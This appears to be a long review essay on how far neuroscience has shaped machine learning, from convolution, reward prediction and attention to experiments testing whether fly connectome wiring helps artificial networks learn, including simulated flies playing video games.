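If the weights are −1, 2 and −1, and the row is dark except for one pixel of brightness 1, the cell centred on that pixel gives 2. The cells on either side give −1, which becomes 0. In a uniformly bright row, every cell gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, so these cells detect a narrow bar and ignore even lighting. An artificial complex cell takes the largest output from several neighbouring simple cells, so it still gives 2 if the bar moves by one pixel within its range. Later layers repeat these two steps on the outputs of earlier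 ones to detect larger and more complicated patterns.

Applying the same weights at every position is called convolution. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to learn these weights in a network that read handwritten digits.

Convolution lets a layer use far fewer weights. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image in 676 positions. If a separate unit at each position were connected to all 784 pixels, the layer would need 529,984 weights. Connecting each unit to only its own nine pixels reduces that to 6,084, and having all the units share the same nine weights reduces it to nine.

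Hubel and Wiesel's recordings support the local patches but contradict the weight sharing. Gershman points out that the simple cells they described were not shifted copies of each other. Their inhibitory areas differed in size and shape, and their patches ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that the patches are larger farther from the centre of gaze. So engineers took local filters and pooling from biology and added weight sharing, which is biologically false but extremely useful.

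Fukushima's network still drew on neuroscience, since any engineer who uses a finding has to simplify it. The assumption is also closer to the truth in other animals, such as the fly, whose motion-detecting circuitry repeats regularly across the eye. But Fukushima built his network without a map of that circuitry.

Neuroscientists later took ideas from machine learning. Hassabis and colleagues describe a study that compared more than 30 artificial networks with activity in the visual areas of humans and monkeys, and deep networks trained on labelled images matched that activity well. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report that many researchers now hope deep networks can serve as theories of perception, cognition and action in brains. Gershman writes that even sophisticated models of the early visual cortex predict its activity only slightly better than an untrained network does, so neuroscientists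 do not yet fully understand the region that inspired convolution.

### Predicting reward

The central difficulty in reinforcement learning is that a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with this by comparing one prediction with the next instead of waiting for the outcome. The prediction error is

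δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received at this step, V is the total reward the system expects from a situation, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The system adjusts V(now) in the direction of δ.

The method explains an effect called second-order conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so the bell has a value of 1. The experimenter then repeatedly shows a light before ringing the bell, without giving any food. With γ = 1, the first time the bell follows the light, δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light gains some value even though food has never followed it.

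Hassabis and colleagues say that research on conditioning was "inextricably intertwined" with the development of TD learning. Gershman accepts that it was an inspiration, but only a fairly weak one. Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the second used TD learning. Their understanding of the engineering problem had changed in between, so Gershman infers that the data were not enough to suggest the algorithm. His argument is good, but the data could still have been necessary, because effects such as second-order conditioning showed what a good learning rule should be able to explain.

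The dopamine research that many people think of as the source of the idea came later. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error δ. Hassabis and colleagues give the same order of events. Much of their disagreement with Gershman is about the word "neuroscience", which they define "in the widest possible sense" to include psychology. The distinction between psychology and the study of neurons matters when deciding whether to map brains, because a conditioning experiment requires an animal, a signal and a reward, but no knowledge of the animal's neurons.

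Zador and colleagues offer newer examples from reinforcement learning, where they say neuroscience-inspired ideas have become concrete: "distributional codes" for dopamine, a theory of the prefrontal cortex as a system that learns how to learn, and a predictive account of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Yet each of these uses reinforcement learning to explain part of the brain, which fits Gershman's account better than theirs.

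### Replay and protected memories

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It stored past experiences and trained on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Successive moments in a game are very similar, and a network that learns only from the latest ones can become unstable. Replay mixes old experiences with new ones.

According to Hassabis and colleagues, theories of memory directly inspired experience replay. An influential 1995 theory holds that the hippocampus records an experience quickly and then replays it during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can absorb it slowly. DeepMind's researchers are credible about what inspired them, but the technique is older than this theory. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had used it for reinforcement learning by 1992. The theory itself came partly from research on artificial networks,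 since it was developed to explain how brains avoid catastrophic forgetting, a failure of those networks in which learning one task erases another. It later encouraged engineers to use experience replay.

Catastrophic forgetting also prompted a borrowing from individual synapses. When an animal learns a task, some of the small spines that hold its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, even as it learns other things. In one experiment, researchers reversed such changes and the animals forgot the task. These findings inspired elastic weight consolidation, a method published in 2017 that makes important weights harder to change:

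L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Changing a weight with an importance of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as changing one with an importance of 0.1 by the same amount. This is about as close as the standard examples come to using synaptic data, but the engineers drew on how synapses change over months, whereas a connectome records a single moment.

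### Attention and the transformer

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind current language models, so its origins matter more than those of any other recent method. Zador and colleagues say its attention mechanism draws on a principle of the cortex, that a brain must direct its processing to relevant inputs.

In a transformer, each word (or part of a word) produces three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The network compares the query of word i with the key of every word j that it can see, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

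aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The output for word i is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. If three words have scores of 2, 0 and 0 after division by √d, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others split the rest.

Some earlier systems more closely resembled animal attention. Hassabis and colleagues describe a 2014 network that looked at an image through a series of "glimpses", choosing where to look next, much as a primate does. This saved computation because the network never processed the whole image in detail. They also connect the attention used in machine translation from 2014 with content-addressable memory, which retrieves a stored item from part of its content and which they trace to neuroscience. But engineers also had a practical reason to invent attention, because earlier translation networks had to compress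 a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and attention let them look back at individual words.

The cortical principle suggests rationing processing, but the transformer calculates a score for every pair of words, including pairs it then almost ignores. Zador and colleagues themselves criticise transformers for performing dense calculations across billions of parameters "at every step regardless of input", which is hard to reconcile with crediting the design to selective processing. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 report on the workshop behind their paper, is more careful. It calls this version of attention "rather abstract" and compares it with the way context changes a cortical neuron's response, though such a resemblance doesn't show that one led to the other.

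### The case for studying brains

Hassabis and colleagues argue that the number of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, that very few would work, and that the human brain is the only proof that one can. They think neuroscience can both suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but turns out to be central to how brains work, engineers have a reason to keep improving it.

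The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a system, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical mechanism that carries it out. Hassabis and colleagues want to learn the brain's goals and algorithms, and contrast this with the Blue Brain Project's attempt to reproduce its mechanism. They concede that neuroscience's contributions have "rarely involved a simple transfer of full-fledged solutions". Their argument therefore defends neuromorphic AI and the borrowing of single ideas, but gives little support to emulation. Their claim that the brain can guide the search for AI designs has also lost some force since 2017, because engineers can now start from language models as well as brains.

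In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that animals are mostly born knowing what to do. A colt walks within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt at birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. Zador contrasts children with a system for answering questions about pictures, which trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask about one question every second for a year to get as many. Many AI researchers concluded instead that children must have a powerful way to learn without labels.

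Such abilities must pass through the genome, which is far too small to list a mammal's connections. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of a connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is a little under a gigabyte. A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, and Zador suspects that this "genomic bottleneck" is an advantage, because rules simple enough to fit are likely to work in many situations. He proposes that engineers look for similar rules. Convolution is already one, since nine shared weights can specify the connections of 676 units. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*,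 Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) have since restated the problem in artificial networks so that researchers can study it quantitatively.

The arithmetic is a good argument for compact rules but a weaker one for connectomes. A wiring map shows the wiring that the rules produced in one animal, as altered by experience, so researchers would have to work backwards to the rules. In 2019 Zador hoped that the MICrONS map of mouse cortex would provide an experimental basis for artificial networks, but the main findings from the map included no new algorithm.

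Zador also weakens the complaint that artificial networks need too much data. He argues that training corresponds to evolution as well as to learning within a lifetime, so the data should be compared with everything an animal's ancestors went through. On that view, training a large model on most of the internet and then teaching it a task with a few examples is not so different from what animals do. He still objects that engineers can reuse all of a network's weights, while an animal passes on only what fits in its genome.

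Zador's final argument is an analogy: aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, but none can swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He thinks the abilities people want from machines are so specifically human that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve" them. He wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Seven years later, he and his co-authors write that language models pass professional examinations, write working code and solve open problems in mathematics. Those models have layers of artificial neurons, but otherwise little of the brain's structure. So the strong form of the argument has failed for language and much of reasoning, though it could still hold for physical skills.

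### The case against

In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), the co-inventor of TD learning, argues against building human insight into machines, because general methods able to use ever more computing power eventually win by a large margin. In chess, the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 outperformed methods based on human knowledge of the game, and something similar happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, the added knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and even held back progress. Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning.

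Sutton never mentions neuroscience in the essay. He criticizes systems based on introspection, built to work "the way the researchers thought their own minds worked". A learning rule taken from the brain would be the kind of general method he recommends. He also notes that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". His argument conflicts more directly with Zador's call for innate structure. The two are compatible if a computer searches for the wiring rules, as evolution did, but not if people copy them from a brain map.

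Sutton's lesson raises a practical problem for anyone who wants to build AI from connectomes, because the computing available for AI grows quickly while brain maps are slow and very expensive to produce. A method that needs a new brain map for each improvement will struggle to keep up with one that improves with more computing power.

Gershman objects that nobody can just look at a brain and see its principles. Researchers have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, and that knowledge has usually come from other fields. Neuroscientists took theories of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's work on communication, models of memory from statistical physics, and models of decision-making from statistics. Jonas and Kording's failure to explain a microprocessor from complete data supports his argument. Some people reply that inspiration from biology is always loose, but Gershman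 answers that if it is loose enough, the claim that biology inspired the work hardly means anything.

He prefers to look for convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues list almost the same thing as one of neuroscience's two benefits to AI, so the disagreement is mainly about whether neuroscience also supplies new ideas.

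Progress since deep learning took off also shows that AI can advance without following the brain closely. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, accepts that many modern advances have no clear parallel in biology. Even Fellous and colleagues, who want more neuroscience in AI, list large differences between current models and brains. Language models break text into tokens, while brains process continuous signals. Most models pass information in only one direction and use dense calculations, while the cortex is full of feedback and the brain activates few neurons at a time. This record can't show that following the brain more closely would have been slower, because hardly anyone tried it with comparable resources.

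### Would engineers have found the ideas anyway?

None of the examples used a connectome, but most could not have. The artificial neuron and the neocognitron both came before the first connectome of any animal, the roundworm's, so the absence of connectomes from the history of machine learning is weak evidence about their future value. The successful borrowings needed very little detail, which is stronger evidence. Fukushima needed to know only roughly how visual cells filter and pool, and a more accurate account of their variety would have led him away from shared weights.

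Engineers would probably have found several of these ideas without neuroscience. Mathematicians and signal engineers already used convolution, and applying the same filter across an image is a sensible way to recognise a shape wherever it appears. Gershman notes that before TD learning, researchers had applied many similar algorithms to reinforcement learning with some success, though nobody fully understood why they worked. Lin was using experience replay in 1992, and attention met a need that arose in machine translation.

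The artificial neuron is the strongest evidence that neuroscience shaped machine learning. A statistician could have arrived at weighted sums and thresholds without studying the brain, but might not have stacked them in layers and kept working on them for decades. From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The group that promoted backpropagation in the 1980s did so partly because they believed human thought arises from many simple units working in parallel. Knowledge of the brain gave them a reason to persist with an unfashionable method before computers were fast enough to show its strengths, which may be neuroscience's largest contribution to machine learning.

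### The 2026 agenda

Zador and colleagues argue that neuroscience will be needed again. Their paper, released in April 2026 and revised in October, grew out of a workshop of about 70 people that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They identify three weaknesses of current AI that they think bigger models are unlikely to fix.

| Weakness | What they would take from biology | What they hope to build |
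|---|---|---|
| Poor physical skills | Bodies and controllers designed together; learning by predicting the results of actions | Robots that cope with unfamiliar homes |
| Little learning after training | Fast and slow memory systems; chemical signals that control when to learn; layered control with reflexes | Systems that learn for years without forgetting |
| High energy and data use | Sparse spikes; memory and computation in the same place | A supercomputer that runs on less than a kilowatt |

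The claim about physical skills is the most persuasive. In 2019 Zador wrote that no machine could load a dishwasher, and the 2026 paper still says that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a table and wash the dishes. The authors support this with everyday examples, such as making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, rather than test results. They acknowledge that robots have learned to walk over natural terrain and that a learned controller has raced drones at champion level. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the drone controller, so even if the gap is real, it may close without much new neuroscience.

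Language models also still stop learning when their training ends. Engineers let them search documents and process millions of tokens at once, but neither makes a lasting change to the model. Fine-tuning does, but it can erase older knowledge. A lack of neuroscience may not be to blame. The theory of fast and slow memory systems dates from 1995 and elastic weight consolidation from 2017, yet Zador and colleagues still describe the problem as unsolved. Engineers have had the principle for decades but have not been able to turn it into a method that works at scale.

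The argument about energy has aged worst. Zador and colleagues contrast about 50 gigawatt-hours for training a leading model with the 20 watts on which a brain runs, which compares a total with a rate. Olin-Ammentorp makes a fairer comparison. A person speaks about 200 words a minute on 20 watts, so each word costs

20 joules per second × 60 seconds / 200 words = 6 joules

Twelve language models running on recent GPUs used less than that per word, but they did so while answering many requests at once. The chip spends a fixed amount of energy k moving the model's weights out of memory, plus an amount m for each request, so the energy per token with b simultaneous requests is roughly m + k/b. If m were 1 joule and k were 60, the chip would use 61 joules per token with one user and 2 joules per token with sixty simultaneous users. A brain is efficient without this sharing, so biology still has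 an advantage for devices that have to work alone, such as a robot or a hearing aid.

The brain also learns with much less energy than large AI models do. By Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. At 100 watts that is 22 megawatt-hours, so 50 gigawatt-hours would support some 2,300 people for the same period. But each person has to learn separately, while a company can copy a trained model. Divided among 10 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours of training comes to 5 kilowatt-hours each. Gershman, who thinks energy is one area where biology gives useful direction, once suggested that a new Harvard institute limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb if it really wanted brain-inspired AI, but the institute did not adopt the limit.

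Zador and colleagues want to pursue all three aims with connectome-based "digital twins", which are simulated brains joined to simulated bodies. They think a coarse-grained twin of the mouse brain is feasible within five years. A primate connectome twin would follow at ten years, adding a six-layered cortex and a developed prefrontal cortex. A functional twin of the human brain would follow at twenty. They accept that a wiring map has to be combined with recordings, models and an accurate body.

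The mouse goal is already less ambitious. In January the workshop report proposed a twin built from a fully mapped mouse connectome in five years, while the October draft proposes only a coarse-grained one. The change is sensible, since a complete map of a mouse brain is still a long way off. The primate goal is much harder. A marmoset, one of the smallest monkeys, has around 600 million neurons, and a macaque has about 6 billion. At the recent zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, mapping their brains would cost $60 billion and $600 billion.

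Zador and colleagues say that five-year forecasts tend to be too optimistic and ten- to twenty-year forecasts too cautious. They cite the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative as programmes that exceeded their long-term goals. The Human Brain Project, which gave up its founder's ten-year goal of simulating a human brain, is a closer precedent.

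## Do networks built from brain data learn better?

Networks with a fly's real wiring have learned some small tasks better than networks with shuffled wiring, but in other tests the advantage is tiny or absent. None of these experiments gives AI developers much reason to replace a standard network with a connectome. Zador and colleagues doubt that bigger models will fix AI's heavy use of data and energy, so a connectome that reduced either would be valuable even if it didn't improve accuracy. In most of the experiments, researchers have focused on accuracy and much less on data or energy use.

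### A fair test

To test whether a brain's wiring helps a network learn, a researcher has to compare two networks that differ only in their wiring. One has the connectome's wiring and the other is a rewired control. Both are the same size, start with weights drawn in the same way, and train on the same examples for the same number of steps. If, across repeated runs, the connectome network becomes more accurate than the control, or reaches the same accuracy with less data or computation, the wiring is probably the reason.

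Rewiring usually works by swapping the ends of connections. If neuron A connects to B, and C connects to D, a swap connects A to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs, so researchers call this degree-preserving rewiring. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) made five swaps for every connection in the male fly's map, which left about 0.6% of the original connections in place.

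Keeping these numbers fixed is important because connectomes have hubs, neurons with far more partners than most, and hubs alone might make a network learn well. Other types of control rule out other explanations.

| Control | What it shares with the connectome | What the connectome rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Numbers of neurons and connections | Any equally sparse network would do as well |
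| Degree-preserving rewiring | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | The hubs are enough |
| Degree-and-weight-matched rewiring | Also the set of connection strengths and each neuron's total output | The mix of strong and weak connections is enough |
| Standard network | Roughly the number of trainable weights | Any network with that many weights would do as well |

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares a fly larva's wiring with 1,000 rewired versions that match it in the numbers and strengths of connections. The network's overall response depended on those numbers and strengths, not on the exact wiring, but the exact wiring determined how the network routed inputs.

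A poor control can make a connectome seem to learn better than it does. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the fly visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues to detect which way an edge was moving, using either the connectome or a random graph. Both networks started with weights from a model already trained on the real wiring, which favored the connectome. After five training steps, the connectome had an error of 0.514 and the random graph had 0.698. Dhiman then removed the bias in the starting weights and improved the control.

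| Starting weights | Control | Control's error minus connectome's, after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| From a trained connectome model | Random graph | 0.184 |
| Fresh | Random graph | −0.002 |
| Fresh | Degree-preserving rewiring | 0.0003 |

The advantage disappeared when both networks started afresh. This result demonstrates the bias well but is weak evidence that the wiring is useless. Dhiman stopped training after five or ten steps, when the errors were still about 0.52. If the software averages the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, so both networks may have learned little. The rewired controls also kept at least two-thirds of the original wiring, because they had only 250,000 swaps for 1.5 million connections.

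### A search method from the fly's sense of smell

In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha developed the best-known algorithm based on a fly circuit. They noticed that the fly's smell circuit does something close to similarity search, the task of finding the stored items most like a new one. Comparing the new item with every stored item in full is slow, so programs give each item a short tag, called a hash, and compare the tags instead. This works if similar items get similar tags.

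*A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) explains how the fly makes a tag for an odour. The odour first activates about 50 glomeruli, structures that each collect signals from one type of smell receptor. The glomeruli pass these signals to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, with each cell receiving input from a handful of glomeruli. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active few percent of Kenyon cells, and the cells that remain active are the tag.

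The small example below has four glomeruli and six Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds two inputs, and only the two strongest cells, shown in bold, stay active.

| Kenyon cell adds | Odour A (9, 1, 4, 2) | Odour B (8, 1, 4, 3) | Odour C (1, 8, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| First and third | **13** | **12** | 4 |
| First and fourth | **11** | **11** | 6 |
| Second and third | 5 | 5 | **11** |
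| Second and fourth | 3 | 4 | **13** |
| Third and fourth | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Odours A and B are similar and get the same tag, while odour C is different and shares no active cells with them. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't know the real wiring, so they chose each Kenyon cell's inputs at random.

The classical method multiplies the item by several sets of random numbers and keeps the results, called random projections. Senge repeated the 2017 comparison and confirmed that the fly method does better with short tags. With four active cells against four random projections, it scored 3.1 times as high on a standard set of handwritten digits, but it did about 98 times as much arithmetic. When Senge let the classical method use that much arithmetic to calculate more projections, it did better than the fly method on every dataset. The difference is smaller if the classical method stores only one bit per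 projection. The fly method may still suit hardware where each active unit takes a lot of resources and arithmetic takes few, but Senge did not test this.

Senge also replaced the random wiring with real wiring from four fly connectomes. Across 168 combinations of brain hemisphere, dataset and tag length, the real wiring scored a median of 1.6% below degree-preserving rewirings. Most of the datasets contained images or words, which Senge had to compress to about 50 numbers and assign to glomeruli at random, so wiring adapted to particular smells could not have helped. Such wiring should have helped with odours, but the real wiring scored slightly lower on those too, in all seven hemispheres. That deficit disappeared when Senge filled in missing odour measurements differently.

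The fly's wiring seems to make the algorithm slightly worse. Some glomeruli reach far more Kenyon cells than others, and evening this out improved the average score by 4 to 6% in every hemisphere. The unevenness is similar in all four flies, so it may serve some purpose other than search. An engineer can leave it out and use the algorithm without a connectome.

### Connectomes as reservoirs

A reservoir is a network whose internal connections stay fixed during training. An input x sets off activity h, which echoes around the network, and only an output layer R learns:

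h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t)),  y(t) = R h(t)

W holds the internal connections, U feeds in the input, and tanh squeezes each neuron's total to between −1 and 1. Training R is quick because the output y is just a weighted sum of the activity. Engineers normally fill W with random numbers, which a connectome can easily replace.

In *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, Morra (2022) used fruit fly wiring for the network's reservoir and trained the output to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The fly reservoirs' performance varied less than that of ordinary random reservoirs in all four sets of trials, and was also better in some of them. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't show which feature of the wiring helped, because a connectome differs from a random reservoir in many ways, including having hubs.

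Other comparisons have been less favourable. Cho and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which random structures performed about as well as biological ones. They also describe 2026 work by McAllister and colleagues in which small pieces of the fly connectome had generally similar raw performance to random reservoirs, but did better for a given total connection strength and were more robust to the loss of neurons. This is the closest these studies come to showing an energy saving, but total connection strength is only a stand-in for energy, because an ordinary chip uses as much power to multiply by a small weight as by a large one.

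### Training the fly's wiring

Since late 2025 several teams have gone further and trained parameters throughout the network, using the connectome to determine which neurons can communicate. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the FlyWire map to control a simulated fly body. Each neuron holds 32 numbers and repeatedly receives a weighted sum of its partners' numbers. The weights stay fixed at the synapse counts, with a plus or minus sign set by the neuron's transmitter. Training adjusts both how neurons respond to their inputs and the layers that link the network to the body.

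All the controllers first learned to imitate a conventional network that could already walk, then trained further by reinforcement learning. The table shows each one's heading error in degrees.

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Connectome, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
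| Degree-preserving rewiring, all equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph, all equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Standard network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

On the sharp turn, the full connectome model's error is 5.26 degrees smaller than the rewired control's. But the control had no synapse counts or signs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wiring. With all connections equal in both networks, the gap shrinks to 2.55 degrees, or 19%. The connectome still does better in every column.

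It isn't clear why the synapse counts and signs helped. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, the same choice that stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in Shiu's fly model. Perhaps the counts matter more than the signs here, or training makes up for the mistake.

Jin and colleagues also report better "sample efficiency", because the connectome model needed fewer updates to match the expert's movements. All the controllers learned from the same recordings, so this shows faster learning but not whether the connectome model would need less data. The connectome model also needs more computation and memory at each step than the standard network. The standard network's low score may partly reflect how it was trained, because the expert was itself a network with the same four hidden layers of 512 units, and it could walk.

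Cho and colleagues tested a fly's wiring on tasks that no fly has ever needed to do, unlike walking, where the wiring might be expected to help. They gave each of the 25.6 million connections in the male fly's map its own trainable weight and kept the input and output layers fixed, the reverse of a reservoir. Training in the output layer therefore can't explain their results.

The first task was to add two whole numbers with a total of at most 100. The network was trained on 3,584 sums and then tested on sums it had not seen in either order. It got 92.77% right on average, compared with 67.93% for degree-preserving rewirings. Individual runs varied a lot, and the connectome network's worst run scored 78.79%.

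In the second task, the network received signals on the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. It had to match the events to a description in a 100-word vocabulary. To score a point, it had to prefer the correct description both for the original events and for the same events in reverse order. Random guessing would do this one time in six. The connectome scored 61.59% and the rewired controls 44.17%, averaged over four ways of placing the inputs and outputs. In a larger comparison using one of those placements, the connectome scored 71.35% and the best of 20 rewired networks 58.85%.

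This is the best evidence so far that something in the fly's wiring helps with unrelated tasks, but it comes from one fly and two artificial tasks. The rewired networks also have far fewer two-way connections. In the connectome, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. Two-way connections could help a network retain a signal until the next one arrives, which might improve performance on both tasks. This could be tested with rewired networks that have as many two-way connections as the connectome. If they performed as well as the connectome, engineers could add two-way connections to a random network and ignore the rest of the map.

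The comparison with a standard network is less convincing. Cho and colleagues built a fully connected network with the same number of trainable weights, and it scored 8.72% on the language task, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. A network that ignores the leg signals will tend to choose the same description for both orders and so fail, which suggests that this one hardly used those signals. It had only 5,058 neurons, against 166,700 in the connectome, and other standard designs might do far better. The connectome also takes a lot of computation to run. It has 25.6 million connections and updates 64 times for each sum, so adding two small numbers takes about 1.6 billion multiplications.

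The real wiring doesn't always outperform rewired networks, even at the fly's own tasks. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model of the 434-neuron circuit that tracks a fly's heading learned to hold a direction to within 1.7 degrees. It beat 29 of 30 random rewirings but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. If the real wiring were no better than the rewired networks, it would still rank seventh or higher out of 31 about 23% of the time, so the second result could easily be chance. When the circuit had to keep track of turns, with the same turning signal sent to every neuron of the input type, all 30 degree-preserving rewirings did better than the real wiring. But *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) reports a clear advantage for the real wiring. On a measure of activity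 in opposing pairs of leg motor neurons, it scored 0.312, while the best of 30 rewired networks scored 0.144.

### Copying activity instead of wiring

Some researchers have used brain data other than connectomes. They trained image classifiers to represent pictures as an animal's visual cortex does, hoping that the classifiers would also inherit the animal's resistance to noise and distortion. Training with mouse recordings from the MICrONS programme increased this resistance, but Attias and colleagues later got much the same resistance using similarities between pixels instead. Their pixel-based targets serve the same purpose as a rewired control, since they keep the training method but remove the brain data.

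Other researchers build models of the cortex into the network. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and their colleagues placed a model of the primate brain's first visual area in front of ordinary image classifiers. Its filters had fixed weights, with sizes and orientations chosen to match recordings from monkeys, and its artificial neurons were randomly noisy, as real ones are. The classifiers became much harder to fool with adversarial attacks and slightly better at handling blur, snow and other common distortions, but slightly less accurate on clean images.

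When the team removed one feature at a time, removing the random noise reduced resistance to attacks the most. Noise is easy to add to any network, and engineers had already used it as a defence. The filters also seem to have contributed, so this result supports brain-like design more than the mouse study does. But filters of this type have been standard in image processing for decades, and a team could use them without making new recordings from animals.

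### Liquid networks

Liquid networks are often described as AI modelled on the worm *C. elegans*, but they contain no map of its brain. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and their colleagues took a simplified equation for how the worm's neurons respond to input:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's state, τ is its basic response time, f grows or shrinks with the input, and A is the value the input pulls the state towards. The effective response time is τ / (1 + τf). If τ is one second and there is no input, the neuron takes about a second to settle. If f rises to 4 per second, it takes a fifth of a second. A liquid neuron can therefore react quickly when a lot is happening and slowly otherwise, and training determines when it speeds up or slows down.

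In 2020 the team showed that a control network of 19 liquid neurons could keep a car in its lane. An ordinary convolutional network first had to turn the camera images into a short list of features, though articles about the result often emphasise the 19 neurons. These neurons were in four layers that loosely followed the worm's path from sensing to movement, and the team used design rules to choose the individual connections.

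Liquid networks did better than standard recurrent networks, which also carry information from one moment to the next, on four of seven prediction tasks and about equally well on the other three. They were slow to run at first because a computer had to solve the equation in many small steps, but the team then found a close approximation that avoids this. That makes liquid networks a useful option for small systems that handle changing signals, such as drones.

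Liquid neural networks are weak evidence for mapping brains, because their useful idea, one equation for how a neuron responds, came from studying cells. The inventors' company, Liquid AI, also moved away from that equation when it began building language models. Its LFM2 models, released in 2025, mostly combine short convolutions with the attention used in transformers.

### Flies that play video games

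In September 2026, within days of the announcement of the male fly connectome, programmers posted videos in which it seemed to play games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes versions for Doom, Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Minecraft, and argues that they are "validating the fly brain map's real-world utility". This claim is far too generous, because most of the simulated flies played badly, and the programmers' own choices may explain why the others did better.

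The software engineer Alex Wormuth's project, in which a simulated fly plays Doom, is one of the better documented. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), his program turns each frame into signals for 3,335 light-sensing neurons and 811 colour-sensing ones, then converts activity elsewhere in the simulated nervous system into turning, moving and shooting. The program also includes a plausible way for the fly to learn. When the character takes damage, it stimulates two dopamine neurons. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* adds that this changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre.

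It hasn't worked so far. Wormuth himself warned that he had no evidence of the model learning to survive longer, and said an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning. He told the New York Times that the fly had killed an enemy but had probably not learned that it needed to (reprinted in Business Standard as *From dancing to playing poker*, 2026). A program that pressed buttons at random would also occasionally kill an enemy. The Mario version, which its developer made "just for fun", repeatedly jumped into a wall.

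In Beat Saber, players swing at blocks in time to music. The fly model that played it looked more skilful, but it had memorised a performance. Mineault reports that the model's author said it was overtrained on one track, did not work on others and made little use of what it saw.

A large network makes this kind of memorisation easy. A three-minute song in a game running at 60 frames a second has 10,800 frames. An output layer with one weight for each of the fly's 166,700 neurons has over 15 times as many adjustable numbers. As long as the activity differs enough from frame to frame, some setting of the weights will produce any sequence of movements the programmer wants, and shuffled wiring would work just as well. The same network would fail on a new song, because the weights encode only that one sequence and no rule for hitting blocks.

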